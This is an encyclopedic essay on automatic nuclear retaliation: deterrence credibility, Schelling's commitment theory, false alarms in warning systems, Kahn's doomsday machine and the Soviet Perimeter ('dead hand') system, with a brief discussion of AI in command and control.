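# Automatic retaliation without human control: credible threats, false alarms and the choice to delegate

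## Deterrent threats, warning systems and human control

Automatic retaliation is a response to an attack that a machine can order by itself once people have switched it on. The idea comes up mostly in nuclear strategy. Governments try to discourage nuclear attacks by threatening to answer in kind, but strategists have long asked whether anyone would believe a government's threat if carrying it out could lead to that government's own destruction. One proposed answer is to let a computer order the response. The Soviet Union developed a partly automatic system, named Perimeter, during the Cold War, and the question has returned as armed forces consider using artificial intelligence (AI) in their warning and command systems. The drawback of full automation is that no one would be in a position to recognize a false alarm before the machine retaliated.

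### Threats that cost the threatener

Deterrence means preventing an act by threatening harm that outweighs its gain. Compellence uses a threat to make someone act, or undo what they have done. The political scientists Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, treat both as forms of coercion and report general agreement that compellence is harder. A target that complies has visibly given in, which may weaken it in the next dispute. People defending what they have also tend to be more resolved than people trying to change things.

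A threat's credibility is how likely the target thinks it is that the threatener will follow through. If the target would gain G from an act, would lose C from retaliation, and puts the chance of retaliation at p, it should hold back when p × C is greater than G. For example, if an attack would gain it 10 and retaliation would mean a loss of 1,000, any p above one per cent is enough to deter it. Nuclear weapons make C enormous, so even a small p can deter. This allows for brinkmanship, which is coercion by deliberately raising a shared risk of disaster. But a threatener cannot set p at will, because the target will try to work out what the threatener would actually do when the moment came.

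A parent driving the family to the seaside might threaten to turn the car round and go home if the children fight again. But the parent wants the holiday too, and has paid for it. The children expect the parent to back down rather than ruin the week, so they fight. The parent is able to carry out the threat, but the children don't believe it because the parent will still be free not to.

A commitment is a step taken in advance that removes the option of backing down or attaches a penalty to it. The parent could announce the rule to the grandparents over the phone, so that relenting would be embarrassing. To remove the option altogether, the parent could use a self-driving car with a microphone, set to turn round at the sound of a fight, with no cancel button. Children who believed the car would turn round would have good reason to keep quiet. But the car would also take them home if the microphone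 picked up a boxing match on the radio, even if they weren't fighting.

Nuclear threats have the parent's problem in an extreme form. Many nuclear-armed states have a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. Schwartz and Horowitz call using nuclear weapons against such a state irrational because it invites devastation in return. Even a leader whose country has already been attacked might hesitate, since retaliation would not bring anyone back and could draw further strikes. Leaders who are willing to retaliate may also be unable to. A decapitation strike kills a state's leaders or cuts their communications so that they cannot order retaliation, and an attacker who expects it to work may discount the threat however resolute those leaders are.

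### From sensor to launch

Shanahan (2025), a retired US general, describes the decision to use a nuclear weapon in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* as the end of a long process with many interdependent systems, though press accounts and films tend to show it as a single dramatic moment. He lists five functions from American doctrine: managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, deciding, and directing the forces to carry out the decision. The American process is unusually well documented. The following stages are drawn from the Congressional Research Service, which briefs the US Congress, and from Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists. A designer could remove a person from any of these stages.

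1. Detection. Infrared satellites pick up the heat of missile launches, and radars in Alaska, Greenland and England watch the polar routes. Machines already do most of this work.
2. Assessment. Staff in warning centres judge whether the signals mean an attack. If software took over that judgement, the president would still decide, but on a machine's reading of events.
3. Consultation. A series of emergency conferences links the president with the defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other commanders, who present the evidence and the options. Software could draw up those options, or designers could drop the stage to save time.
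4. Decision. The president alone can authorise nuclear use and needs nobody's agreement. To take the president out, a designer would write down in advance the conditions under which a launch order goes out.
5. Order. The command centre at the Pentagon turns the decision into a short encrypted message and sends it to the forces by several radio and satellite routes. A machine could generate and send the message unaided.
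6. Launch. Crews check the message against sealed codes, and two people must act together before anything fires. A direct link from the order to the missiles would remove the last people able to refuse.

A president who wants to fire before an attack lands has very little time. Missiles from Russian territory could arrive in about 30 minutes, according to the Congressional Research Service, and missiles from submarines near the coast in perhaps half that. Some analysts estimate that, after the mechanical and administrative steps, the president would have less than 10 minutes to take in the information and choose. After the president orders an attack, commanders can still recall bombers, but Hays notes that nobody can disable a land-based intercontinental missile after launch.

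Removing people has very different effects at different stages. When people talk about automatic retaliation, most have in mind replacing the president's decision with a set of written conditions. Replacing the assessment staff looks milder and may be harder to spot, because a president who approves whatever the screen recommends is still formally in charge. Shanahan worries that leaders may not know how far AI has shaped the information they receive, and that under stress they may fall into automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. During the Cold War, the United States also had one command interpret the warning data and another control the bombers and missiles, a separation that Hays describes as a guard against automatic or accidental launch.

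### Degrees of human control

Four arrangements cover most of the ground.

| Arrangement | What starts the launch | What a person can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | A person's decision | Decline to launch |
| Semi-automatic | Set conditions pass launch authority to a human crew, and the crew decides | Decline to launch, at the level of the crew |
| Automatic with override | Set conditions alone | Stop the response, if there is time |
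| Fully automatic | Set conditions alone | Nothing, once the conditions are met |

A semi-automatic system such as Perimeter resembles predelegation, in which leaders authorize subordinates in advance to use nuclear weapons in stated circumstances. But the semi-automatic system uses sensors and switches, rather than an officer's judgment, to establish that those circumstances have arrived.

Schwartz and Horowitz point out that someone must design even a fully automatic retaliation system and turn it on, and that a leader may be reluctant to do either. A fixed list of rules ("if these sensors trip and this communications link is dead, then launch") would be enough to run such a system without AI. Using machine learning, in which a program finds its own patterns in past data, adds a further problem, since its designers may be unable to say why it produced a given output.

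Governments do not use these terms consistently. "Human on the loop" commonly describes a person who supervises an automatic system and can step in, which is the override row of the table. But Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, found no shared definition of "in the loop", "on the loop" or "human control". One government may use "human control" to mean that a person must approve a launch, while another may use it to mean that a person can interrupt one. The two arrangements offer very different protection against a false alarm that lasts a few minutes.

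### Warning or detonation

The choice of trigger for an automatic system matters about as much as the degree of human control. Hays sets out three points at which a state could respond to a large nuclear attack: when its sensors confirm incoming missiles, after the first warheads explode, or after the whole attack is over (which planners call "riding it out"). The United States is deliberately unclear about which it would favour.

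Launch on warning means firing when sensors indicate incoming missiles, before any has exploded. A related term, "launch under attack", is used inconsistently. Hays uses it for a response after the first detonations. Su and colleagues observe that the US defence and state departments tend to use it for a launch based on warnings from several independent sensors, before anything has exploded, and they call that usage misleading. In an official document, the phrase may therefore refer to a launch either before or after the first detonation.

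A trigger on warning lets a state fire its land-based missiles before the attacker can destroy them, but it relies on indirect evidence from heat and radar echoes, which software must interpret. A trigger on detonation waits until sensors detect nuclear explosions, which produce light, shock waves and radiation. A faulty chip is unlikely to produce false readings of all three at once, so this trigger is much safer against false alarms. It is not perfect, because sensors that register an explosion may not establish who caused it or whether it was an accident. By the time they register one, the leaders may be dead and many of the missiles destroyed, so a state that relies on this trigger needs weapons and communications that can survive the first strikes.

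### False alarms and missed attacks

A warning system can report an attack that is not happening (a false positive, or false alarm) or fail to report one that is (a false negative). It is hard to reduce both kinds of error together. If the microphone in the car trips at any raised voice, the car will turn round for a sing-along, but if it trips only at a scream, it will miss a quiet pinching match.

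A detector combines its readings into a score and sounds the alarm when the score passes a threshold. The false-positive rate is the chance that the score passes the threshold when there is no attack, and the false-negative rate is the chance that it stays below when there is one. Lowering the threshold makes the detector more sensitive, so it catches more real attacks but also mistakes more harmless events, such as flocks of birds, for attacks. As long as some peaceful events score higher than some real attacks, moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. Only better information, which separates the two sets of scores, can reduce both.

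A second sensor is one way to get better information. American practice is to require confirmation from two sensors that work on different physical principles, typically infrared satellites and ground radar. Suppose, for illustration, that each sensor gives a false alarm on one night in 100 and misses one attack in 100, and that their errors are independent. Requiring both to agree cuts false alarms to one night in 10,000, but raises missed attacks to about two in 100, because a miss by either sensor now blocks the alarm. If an alarm from either sensor is enough, missed attacks fall to one in 10,000, but false alarms rise to about two nights in 100. These figures depend on the errors being independent, and the second sensor adds little if both feed the same faulty computer.

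The people who run nuclear forces face a version of this trade-off in the weapons themselves. Hays describes an "always/never" rule, under which the weapons must always work when the president orders their use and never otherwise. Spare communication routes and quick procedures help a genuine order get through, but they can also make it more likely that weapons are used without one. Codes and second signatures help prevent that, but can delay a genuine order.

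Su and colleagues warn that fear of fast, stealthy strikes that existing systems might miss could lead states to adopt AI more quickly and widely. But a learning system needs examples, and there have been very few nuclear crises to learn from. The designer of an automatic system has to set its threshold beforehand, for circumstances nobody has seen. A human on duty can consider things that no one wrote into the threshold, such as whether the reported attack makes sense, as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did in 1983.

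### The argument and where people dispute it

The case for automatic retaliation, together with the main objection to it, comes down to three claims.

1. While someone can still cancel a threat, an adversary may doubt it.
2. That doubt gives a government a reason to delegate the threat to a machine that no one can stop.
3. Once the government has delegated it, the machine's errors are final.

Each claim has serious critics. Schwartz and Horowitz describe a long-running dispute over whether nuclear threats work for anything beyond self-defence, with sceptics holding that threats made for offensive purposes are not believable. Schwartz and Horowitz accept that nuclear weapons appear to deter a massive nuclear attack on a country's own territory, and the weapons have done so with people making the decision. If believing there is a few per cent chance of retaliation is enough to deter an attacker,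 the remaining doubt about whether people would retaliate may not need to be removed. Some analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service go further and argue that a president deters better when able to choose between a prompt and a delayed response.

The reason to delegate is also open to question. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that a computer makes the threat more believable because the ruinous consequences of carrying it out do not affect the computer's actions unless its programmers build that consideration in. They also say clearly that this makes nuclear war more likely, and they advise against building such systems. The added credibility also depends on the adversary believing that the machine exists and is switched on. Other remedies include missile submarines, which may survive a first strike and so allow a president to wait, and predelegation, which lets subordinates order retaliation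 if the leaders are lost, so that no decision passes to a computer.

Whether errors become final depends largely on the design. A system triggered by a detonation would not respond to most false alarms, and an override could stop a response that had begun by mistake. Some writers expect AI to make warning more accurate, which Hays thinks could leave more time for human discussion if designers get it right. The human check may be weaker than it looks when the person has less than 10 minutes and tends to trust the screen. But a person who can stop a mistaken launch can also call off a justified one, so an adversary who knows about the override again has reason to doubt the threat.

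## The case for a threat that no one can call off

The argument for leaving out the override comes from the theory of bargaining. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) observed that people can often get better terms by giving up some of their freedom to choose. In one of his examples, a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house. The seller knows this, so the buyer gets nowhere by announcing that he will not go above $16,000. He therefore makes an enforceable bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000, more than the house is worth to him, so the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

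But the seller can undo the buyer's commitment by offering the third person a modest sum to cancel the bet. The third person may well accept, since he would get nothing from a sale at $16,000. A commitment that nobody within reach can cancel works better. Schelling mentions time locks on bank vaults, and trucks with signs saying that the driver does not control the alarm and lock. A robber has little to gain by threatening a bank manager who cannot open the vault.

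In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling discussed what this means for nuclear threats. Some threats need no special arrangement to be believed. When Churchill said that the British would fight on the beaches, nobody imagined that he had first calculated whether it was worthwhile. Threats on behalf of other countries are harder to believe. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) note in *Out of the Loop* that Charles de Gaulle, the French president, questioned whether the United States would trade New York for Paris.

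For these harder cases, Schelling made the argument for an unstoppable threat about as strongly as anyone has. If the United States could arrange things so that it had to carry out its threat whether it wanted to or not, Soviet leaders who understood this and had control over themselves would not cross the line. Because the United States would then never have to carry out the threat, making the arrangement would not even be crazy, and the size of the disaster would hardly count against it. But Schelling doubted that the United States could get anyone to believe the threat. The Soviet leaders would expect the Americans to think again at the last minute and give them what his children called "one more chance".

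### A game with two moves

A small game shows why that last chance matters. An attacker decides whether to attack, and a defender then decides whether to retaliate. The numbers are invented, and negative numbers are losses.

| What happens | Attacker | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 0 |
| Attack, no retaliation | +10 | −20 |
| Attack, then retaliation | −100 | −70 |

The attack lowers the defender's payoff by 20, and retaliating lowers it by a further 50, perhaps because it provokes a second wave of missiles. Both sides know these figures and act on them.

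Backward induction solves such a game by working out the last move first, then the move before it. A human defender who has just been attacked has lost 20 whatever happens next. Retaliating would raise the total loss to 70, so the defender does nothing. The attacker can work this out in advance and attacks, because attacking yields +10 and holding back yields 0. The defender may have sincerely threatened retaliation for years, but that does not deter the attacker, who considers only what the defender will want to do after the attack.

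Now suppose the defender first switches on a machine that retaliates after any attack and that nobody can stop. The defender no longer has the last move. An attack would give the attacker −100, so the attacker holds back and both sides get 0, which is 20 better for the defender than without the machine.

Finally, suppose the defender has a button that can cancel the machine's response at the last moment. If an attack comes, the machine starts its launch sequence, and the defender must choose between losing 20 by cancelling and losing 70 by letting the launch continue, so the defender cancels. The attacker foresees this too and attacks, just as it would if the machine had never been built.

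The case for full automation rests on this result, which depends on some generous assumptions. The machine in the game never mistakes a false alarm for an attack. The attacker knows the machine exists, believes it works, and has no reason to attack beyond the 10 it hopes to gain.

Writers on nuclear strategy often tell the same story with cars. In the game of chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. Each would rather swerve than crash, but would much rather the other driver did the swerving. Automating a nuclear launch, Schwartz and Horowitz suggest, is like throwing the steering wheel out of the window. The other driver sees that the first car can no longer turn, and has to turn instead. (The trick fails if the other driver isn't looking, which is roughly what goes wrong in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, or if both drivers throw out their wheels at once.)

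In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the driver keeps the wheel but speeds up until he cannot stop. Schelling connects this with the legal doctrine of "last clear chance", which holds a party responsible for an accident if they could still have prevented it when the other party no longer could. A driver who makes himself unable to stop leaves that last chance to the other driver, just as a government with a machine it cannot stop leaves it to its adversary.

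### Why an override is so awkward

An override meant for false alarms can also be used when the attack is real, and by then the threat has failed and has no deterrent value left. Schelling noted that both sides then have an interest in undoing the commitment, since neither gains from carrying it out, but they may fail because they disagree about how to do it. He went further in the 1966 chapter, saying that deterrence usually fails because someone thought they had spotted a way out that the American government had neglected to close.

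A government might try to keep a cancel button but give it to someone who would use it only for false alarms. Schelling mentions the possibility of handing a threat to an agent whose salary or reputation depends on carrying it out, and who suffers none of the further consequences. The agent could check whether the attack was real and, if it was, would have no reason to cancel. This might work for a debt collector, but in a nuclear war the agent would probably have family in a city that the next wave of missiles would hit, and so would have a reason to cancel.

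Some governments have tried to stop leaders from calling off a military response while still relying on people to carry it out. A Norwegian directive of 1949, which Schelling describes, required officers to mobilize if an armed attack came, even without a government order, and to assume that any order to stop was false. Swiss soldiers received similar instructions in 1940. The main purpose seems to have been discipline and morale, but Schelling thought such orders might also help to deter an invader. They also have an advantage over a machine, which Schelling does not discuss, because an officer who heard a mistaken report of an invasion could check it in person. A report of missiles that are still 20 minutes away is much harder to check.

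### How likely retaliation has to be

The game so far has allowed only two possibilities, that retaliation is certain or that it will not happen. An attacker would usually be unsure. If p is again the chance that the attacker puts on retaliation, attacking brings 10 with probability 1 − p and −100 with probability p, so on average it is worth

10 × (1 − p) − 100 × p = 10 − 110p.

Holding back is worth 0, so the attacker should hold back when 110p is greater than 10, or when p is above 10/110, about 9 per cent. The 110 is the difference retaliation makes to the attacker, who ends up 100 down instead of 10 up. Schelling derived the general version in 1960. If the attacker would gain 1 from an unpunished attack and lose X from a punished one, the chance of retaliation has to be above 1/(1 + X). This is 1/11 when the loss is ten times the gain, as it is here.

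Suppose the defender would always cancel retaliation if possible, but the override works in time only nine times in ten. Retaliation then has a 10 per cent chance of happening, and an attack is worth 10 − 11 = −1 to the attacker, which is barely enough to deter it. If the person in charge of the override recognizes every false alarm, it would also prevent retaliation in nine out of ten of those cases. A defender facing this particular attacker can therefore keep some human control, as long as that control is somewhat unreliable and the attacker knows it.

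The 9 per cent depends heavily on the attacker's situation, however. The next table changes one figure at a time.

| Case | Unpunished attack | Punished attack | Holding back | Chance of retaliation needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | +10 | −100 | 0 | 9% |
| Heavier punishment | +10 | −1,000 | 0 | 1% |
| Larger prize | +50 | −100 | 0 | 33% |
| Attacker fears being struck first | +10 | −100 | −50 | 55% |

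The last row matters most, because an attacker who expects the defender to strike soon does not get 0 by waiting. If waiting looks as bad as being punished, no threat will deter the attacker, even one that a perfect machine would carry out. Schelling made the same point when he wrote that a potential enemy needs some tolerable alternative, or it will react like a trapped lion.

### Whether only a machine will do

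Some people make a stronger case for automation, that a threat to do something ruinous is credible *only* when no human can intervene. The two-move game seems to prove this because it assumes a leader who calculates perfectly and cares about nothing except the further loss of 50, so the probability that the human defender retaliates is exactly zero. Anything that would raise that probability above about 9 per cent in the worked example would refute the "only", and there are several candidates.

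Anger is one reason a threat to retaliate can be credible even when someone could still call it off. A leader who has just lost several cities might retaliate with nothing to gain by it, and an attacker would be rash to put the chance of this below one in ten. Schelling remarks that a threatener can pretend to be vengeful, though this is probably easiest for people who really are. His later chapter borrows a chemist from Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, who supplies explosives to anarchists and walks about London with a bomb in his jacket. The police know who he is but leave him alone, because they believe he would blow himself up along with anyone who tried to arrest him. His threat is credible even though he holds the trigger and could decide not to squeeze it.

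Most governments cannot behave like Conrad's chemist, but they can't guarantee that they will stay calm either. In October 1962, after the discovery of Soviet missiles in Cuba, President Kennedy said that the United States would answer any nuclear missile launched from Cuba against a country in the western hemisphere with a full retaliatory response against the Soviet Union. This conflicted with his policy of responding in proportion to an attack. Schelling argued that even if Kennedy had promised restraint, a single explosion might still have set off an all-out war.

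Reputation can also make retaliation the better choice. In the game, backing down spares the defender a loss of 50. If it also encouraged other attacks that would make the defender lose more than 50, the defender would do better to retaliate, and the attacker would know it. Schelling thought that this was the main reason the United States was committed in so many places during the Cold War. The 7,000 American soldiers in West Berlin could not have stopped the Soviet army, but if they had died there, no president could have let it pass without Soviet leaders doubting American commitments everywhere else. The argument works for a blockade or a limited invasion, but it weakens as the attack gets bigger, since a country that has lost most of its cities has less use for a reputation. Anger presumably becomes a stronger motive to retaliate as the attack gets bigger.

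Predelegation can pass the decision to people who are more likely to retaliate. Schwartz and Horowitz report that American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan used it in various circumstances. Schelling thought such proposals were partly meant to replace civilian hesitancy with military boldness, or at least to give that impression. The condition is already met if an attacker thinks that one in ten of the commanders who might be in charge would fire.

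Together, these can bring the chance of retaliation to 9 per cent even if each is much less likely. Suppose the attacker puts the chance of retaliation out of anger at 4 per cent, the chance of retaliation by a commander acting on delegated authority at 3 per cent, and the chance of accidental retaliation in the confusion after the attack at 3 per cent. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.96 × 0.97 × 0.97, or nearly 10 per cent.

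So the "only" is wrong, at least as a general claim. It could still be true that automation makes a threat *more* credible, a more modest claim that Schwartz and Horowitz make and have tested in experiments. A machine that raised p from 10 per cent to near certainty would change the decision of the attacker in the last row of the table, but not that of the attacker in the first row, who was already deterred. Nobody can measure p, however, and a government that feels unsure about it may be tempted to automate for the sake of certainty it doesn't need.

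### The threat that leaves something to chance

Schelling also proposed a rival remedy, which he called "the threat that leaves something to chance". It is the theory behind the brinkmanship described earlier. He added that the war might start without anyone choosing it.

Schelling's threat works because the outcome is partly outside the leader's control. A vague threat, such as "we may retaliate", lacks this effect because it admits that the choice is still open, and the adversary can go back to working out what the leader would choose. Schelling lists several ways events could escape the leader's control, including a false alarm, a mechanical failure, someone's panic, and one side misreading the other. All of these become more likely in a crisis, when forces go on alert and people expect the worst. Soviet leaders contemplating an invasion might be quite sure that no American president would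 choose nuclear war in response, and still worry that the invasion would lead to one.

His example is two people in a rowing boat. If one says "Row, or I'll tip the boat over and drown us both", the other will not believe it. If the first starts rocking the boat so that it might tip over, the other has a reason to row.

In its pure form the threat uses a box with a roulette wheel inside. The threatener starts the box and shows the adversary that nothing can stop it until the adversary gives in. The wheel spins once a day, and if it lands on one particular number, the box starts a total war. If the chance of war is 1 per cent a day, an adversary who holds out for ten days runs a risk of 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6 per cent, just over the threshold in the worked example. Each day also gives the adversary another opportunity to give in before war starts.

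The roulette box is also an automatic machine that no one can override, and Schelling says in a footnote that a more automatic box may be safer, because the adversary has less reason to hold out and test the threatener's nerve. Both remedies therefore put something beyond human control, though to different degrees. An attack is certain to lead to war with an unstoppable retaliation system, but probably won't with the box or in a crisis that gets slightly out of hand.

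Schelling also worked out when the smaller threat is better. Some attackers will attack whatever the threat, perhaps because they misheard it or have already given orders they cannot take back. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance of facing such an attacker, and that any retaliation threat above the threshold deters everybody else. In the two-move game, a defender with no threat loses 20. A defender with a certain threat loses 70 on 5 per cent of occasions, or 3.5 on average. A defender whose threat has only a 10 per cent chance of being carried out loses 20 plus a tenth of 50 on those occasions, or 1.25 on average. Both threats are far better than none, but the certain one leads to nearly three times the average loss of the uncertain one and deters nobody extra.

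The risk of accidents strengthens the point. One of Schelling's examples is a driver with an armed hitchhiker in the car. The driver can speed up and threaten to kill them both unless the man throws the gun out of the window, but they may crash before the man has time to comply. If the risk of carrying out a threat by mistake rises in proportion to the chance of carrying it out on purpose, as Schelling assumes in this part of his analysis, then the best threat has a chance of being carried out that is just high enough to deter. A retaliation system that randomly let through one launch order in ten would respond to a tenth as many false alarms as a system that let them all through, and it would still deter the attacker in the worked example.

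A defender has two reasons to want a larger margin. Schelling assumes that attackers come in two kinds, those the threshold deters and those nothing deters. If their preferences vary more smoothly, each increase in the chance of retaliation deters a few more. A defender who doesn't know the attacker's figures would also be unwise to set the wheel at 10 per cent.

A shared risk of accident also deters only if the attacker's own behaviour raises it. If warning systems were so bad that there was a 10 per cent chance of accidental war every year whatever anyone did, an attacker would gain no safety by holding back. To deter, the attack itself must increase the risk by more than about 9 percentage points. Badly maintained computers are just as dangerous when no one is attacking, but the risk they create then adds nothing to deterrence.

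A more basic objection is that wars do not start by themselves. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that the usual ways of leaving something to chance still require a human being to press the button. They quote the political scientists Pauly and McDermott, who say that leaders must make a conscious choice to use nuclear weapons unless a doomsday machine already exists. If so, the adversary can ask what a leader would choose, and the original problem returns. This is a fair criticism of anyone who talks as though a crisis could become a nuclear war without anyone choosing it. But a frightened leader with bad information also makes a conscious choice, and the adversary cannot count on that leader to choose what careful calculation would recommend. The threat can work as long as the adversary thinks there is an appreciable chance of somebody choosing badly.

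### Kahn's doomsday machine

In 1960, the year of *The Strategy of Conflict*, Herman Kahn of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, took the idea of certain retaliation to its extreme. In *On Thermonuclear War* he imagined a computer connected to enough nuclear bombs to destroy the Earth. Air Force Magazine's *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014) explains that it would go off by itself if anyone attacked the United States, and that nobody would be able to stop it. Kahn was not recommending it. Many people at the time assumed that any nuclear war would lead instantly and unstoppably to mass death. Kahn thought this was absurd and used the machine to dramatize the point.

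Herman Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable, according to the Hudson Institute, a research organization he helped to found. The doomsday machine does remarkably well on the first three. It might also be cheap, since its bombs would not need missiles, and engineers could conceivably make it very unlikely to go off by accident. But it is not controllable. *Courtship Doctrine*, Nicoll's review of Kahn's book, reports that Kahn rejected such devices as "excessively inflexible".

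Human control is a separate requirement from preventing accidents. A machine with flawless sensors could still destroy the world because a reckless leader ignored the threat, or because a rebellious officer fired one missile without permission. In both cases the machine would be working as its designers intended. People would know that the response was absurdly out of proportion but could not stop it.

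The enormous punishment that makes the doomsday machine so frightening also means that it must almost never fail to deter, as the two-move game illustrates. Suppose that the loss from an unanswered attack is still 20, but the defender's further loss from the end of the world is 1,000,000 instead of 50. Even if an attack were certain without the machine, the machine would be worth having only if the chance of its going off were below 20 in 1,000,020, or about one in 50,000. With the original further loss of 50, the limit is 20 in 70, or nearly 29 per cent.

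## The case for automatic retaliation if leaders are killed

Decapitation prevents a leader who would retaliate from ordering it, because the leader is dead, cut off or out of time. This differs from the two-move game, in which the defender could retaliate but would rather not.

In that game, a chance of retaliation above about 9 per cent was enough to deter the attacker. Suppose the leader is certain to retaliate if able to, but the attacker thinks a decapitation strike has a 95 per cent chance of success. The chance of retaliation is then only 5 per cent, so the attacker strikes. Now suppose a crew in a deep bunker can order a launch once the leaders are dead, and the attacker thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that they would. The total chance of retaliation rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.3, or about a third, which is well above the level needed to deter the attacker.

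A backup system for retaliation can deter an attack on a leader without taking away the leader's power to hold fire, because the backup matters only once the leader has been killed. The crew running it can even have doubts about launching, as long as the attacker cannot count on them to do nothing.

Both superpowers had reason to worry about decapitation. Blair (2014), a former American missile launch officer and scholar of nuclear command, describes declassified studies that the journalist Eric Schlosser obtained. All of them concluded that a few Soviet weapons could kill the American political and military leadership and destroy its means of sending launch orders. Soviet officials were at least as worried. According to the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, almost all the interviewees had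 believed that the United States was preparing for a first strike.

To make retaliation possible if leaders were killed, American presidents gave conditional launch authority to senior and mid-grade generals and admirals. Soviet leaders would not delegate this authority in advance, Blair writes, because doing so was unacceptable in a political culture of centralized control. Instead, they dug deep command bunkers and built what became known as the "dead hand".

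### Perimeter, step by step

Much of the public description of Perimeter comes from Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on it and later talked to the journalist Nicholas Thompson for an article in *Wired* (Thompson 2009). David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* gives a similar account. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig 2025) describes the wider Soviet procedure. Together, these sources describe five steps.

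1. Activation. In peacetime, Soviet missiles were physically unable to carry out a launch order. After an alarm, the duty officer at the General Staff would set up a conference call that probably included the General Secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agreed, they would send a "preliminary command" from terminals in their briefcases. This did not launch anything. It opened the channels through which a launch order could travel, and it authorized at least one reserve command post to issue that order under certain conditions. In Yarynich's simpler version, a high official switches Perimeter on during a crisis.
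2. Detonation. A network of seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors looks for signs that a nuclear weapon has exploded on Soviet soil.
3. The link to the leadership. If the sensors find such signs, the system checks whether any line to the General Staff's war room still works. If one does, and there are no further signs of attack for a period that was probably between 15 minutes and an hour, the system shuts down. Its designers assumed that in this case someone with authority was still alive to give the order.
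4. Transfer of authority. If the lines are dead, authority to launch passes immediately to whoever is on duty in a protected bunker, bypassing the usual chain of command. Hoffman describes three officers in a deep, globe-shaped bunker who would then have to decide.
5. Command rockets. If the officers decide to launch, they fire rockets that carry radio transmitters in place of warheads. As these cross the country, they broadcast the launch order directly to the silos, so the order can get through even if the headquarters in between have gone.

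Soviet engineers tested the last step in flight. *The Dead Hand* (Smith, 2009) reports that on 13 November 1984 a missile took off from Kapustin Yar, in southern Russia, and about forty minutes later an intercontinental missile rose from a silo in Kazakhstan. Western satellites picked up the launch, but it seemed unremarkable. The command rockets entered service in January 1985.

The United States also had command rockets for delivering an order that a person had given, so the rockets alone do not make a dead hand. Podvig uses "Perimeter" for the communication system with the rockets, and "Dead Hand" for an arrangement in which the reserve post would issue the order automatically. Many writers use the names interchangeably, which probably explains some of the disagreement about what the Soviet Union built. A Russian report translated by the blog Russian Defense Policy describes Perimeter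 as part of a larger system that included a flying command post, radio relay aircraft and mobile command missiles.

### Whether people kept the decision

In 1993 Blair told the *New York Times* that Russia had a machine that could order a nuclear counter-strike after an enemy had killed the country's leaders. *The Independent* reported the next day that other specialists thought this unlikely but not impossible. Blair later described the system as semi-automatic, though in a 2014 article he again wrote that it "automated retaliation".

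Former Soviet officials have also contradicted one another. Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the missile forces, said in 1992 that once activated in a crisis, the system would launch all the missiles automatically, even if every command centre had been destroyed. Andrian Danilevich, a former doctrine adviser to the chief of the General Staff, said the same year that the military had considered an automatic trigger and rejected it as too dangerous. In 1993 Vitaly Katayev, a Communist Party official responsible for arms policy, said that the system had been working since the early 1980s but was not completely automatic. Viktor Surikov, from a missile research institute, said that engineers had designed an automatic version and that Marshal Akhromeyev had rejected it on Korobushin's advice.

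These men were recalling secret work, some of it years old, and they may have been describing different designs. Documents are better evidence, and those Podvig cites support the people who remembered that full automation was rejected. They suggest that in the 1980s Soviet officials discussed a fully automatic mode, which leaders would switch on during a "threatening period" after warning the adversary. The idea did not win enough support, and the command system never operated in that mode. Podvig concludes that even with the leadership out of contact, someone in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation before a launch. Yarynich and Hoffman also describe people in the bunker. The system the Soviet Union ran was therefore most likely semi-automatic.

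It is harder to say how much difference that human presence made. Podvig writes that outsiders don't know how much freedom the crew of the reserve post would have had. The officers would have been cut off from their superiors, with sensors indicating nuclear explosions and a checklist to follow. Thompson asked Yarynich whether an officer in that position would simply launch, since soldiers learn to follow checklists. Yarynich answered, "I cannot say if I would push the button." He had helped to build the system, so if he didn't know, an attacker could hardly have been confident that the crew would launch or that they wouldn't.

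### What is known of it today

Russian officials have said some form of Perimeter still exists. Sergei Karakayev, the commander of the missile forces, confirmed in 2011 that it was operational. The Moscow Times (2020) reported that President Putin urged officials in November 2020 to keep upgrading the nuclear command systems, however modern they already were. Dmitry Medvedev, the former president, alluded to the Dead Hand during an online quarrel with Donald Trump in 2025, and Trump replied that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move.

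It is unclear who or what would give the order today, and even a working system might have little left to launch. Viktor Yesin, a retired general from the missile forces, warned in 2018 that Perimeter might become ineffective if the United States left the treaty banning land-based medium-range missiles, which it did the following year. Missiles based in Europe could reach many Russian silos within minutes and could destroy the missiles inside before a launch order reached them.

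### Whether a backup lets leaders wait

Thompson found a surprising argument for the Soviet system, that it made a mistaken war less likely. The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009) quotes his explanation that the Soviets built it partly "to deter themselves". This would help explain why they kept it secret, since an enemy can't be deterred by a system it doesn't know about. A leader who sees an alarm and fears he may be dead in ten minutes has a strong reason to launch at once. If he knows that others will be able to retaliate after his death, he can switch on the backup and wait to see whether any warheads explode. Yarynich told Thompson that the system removes "unique responsibility" from politicians and the military.

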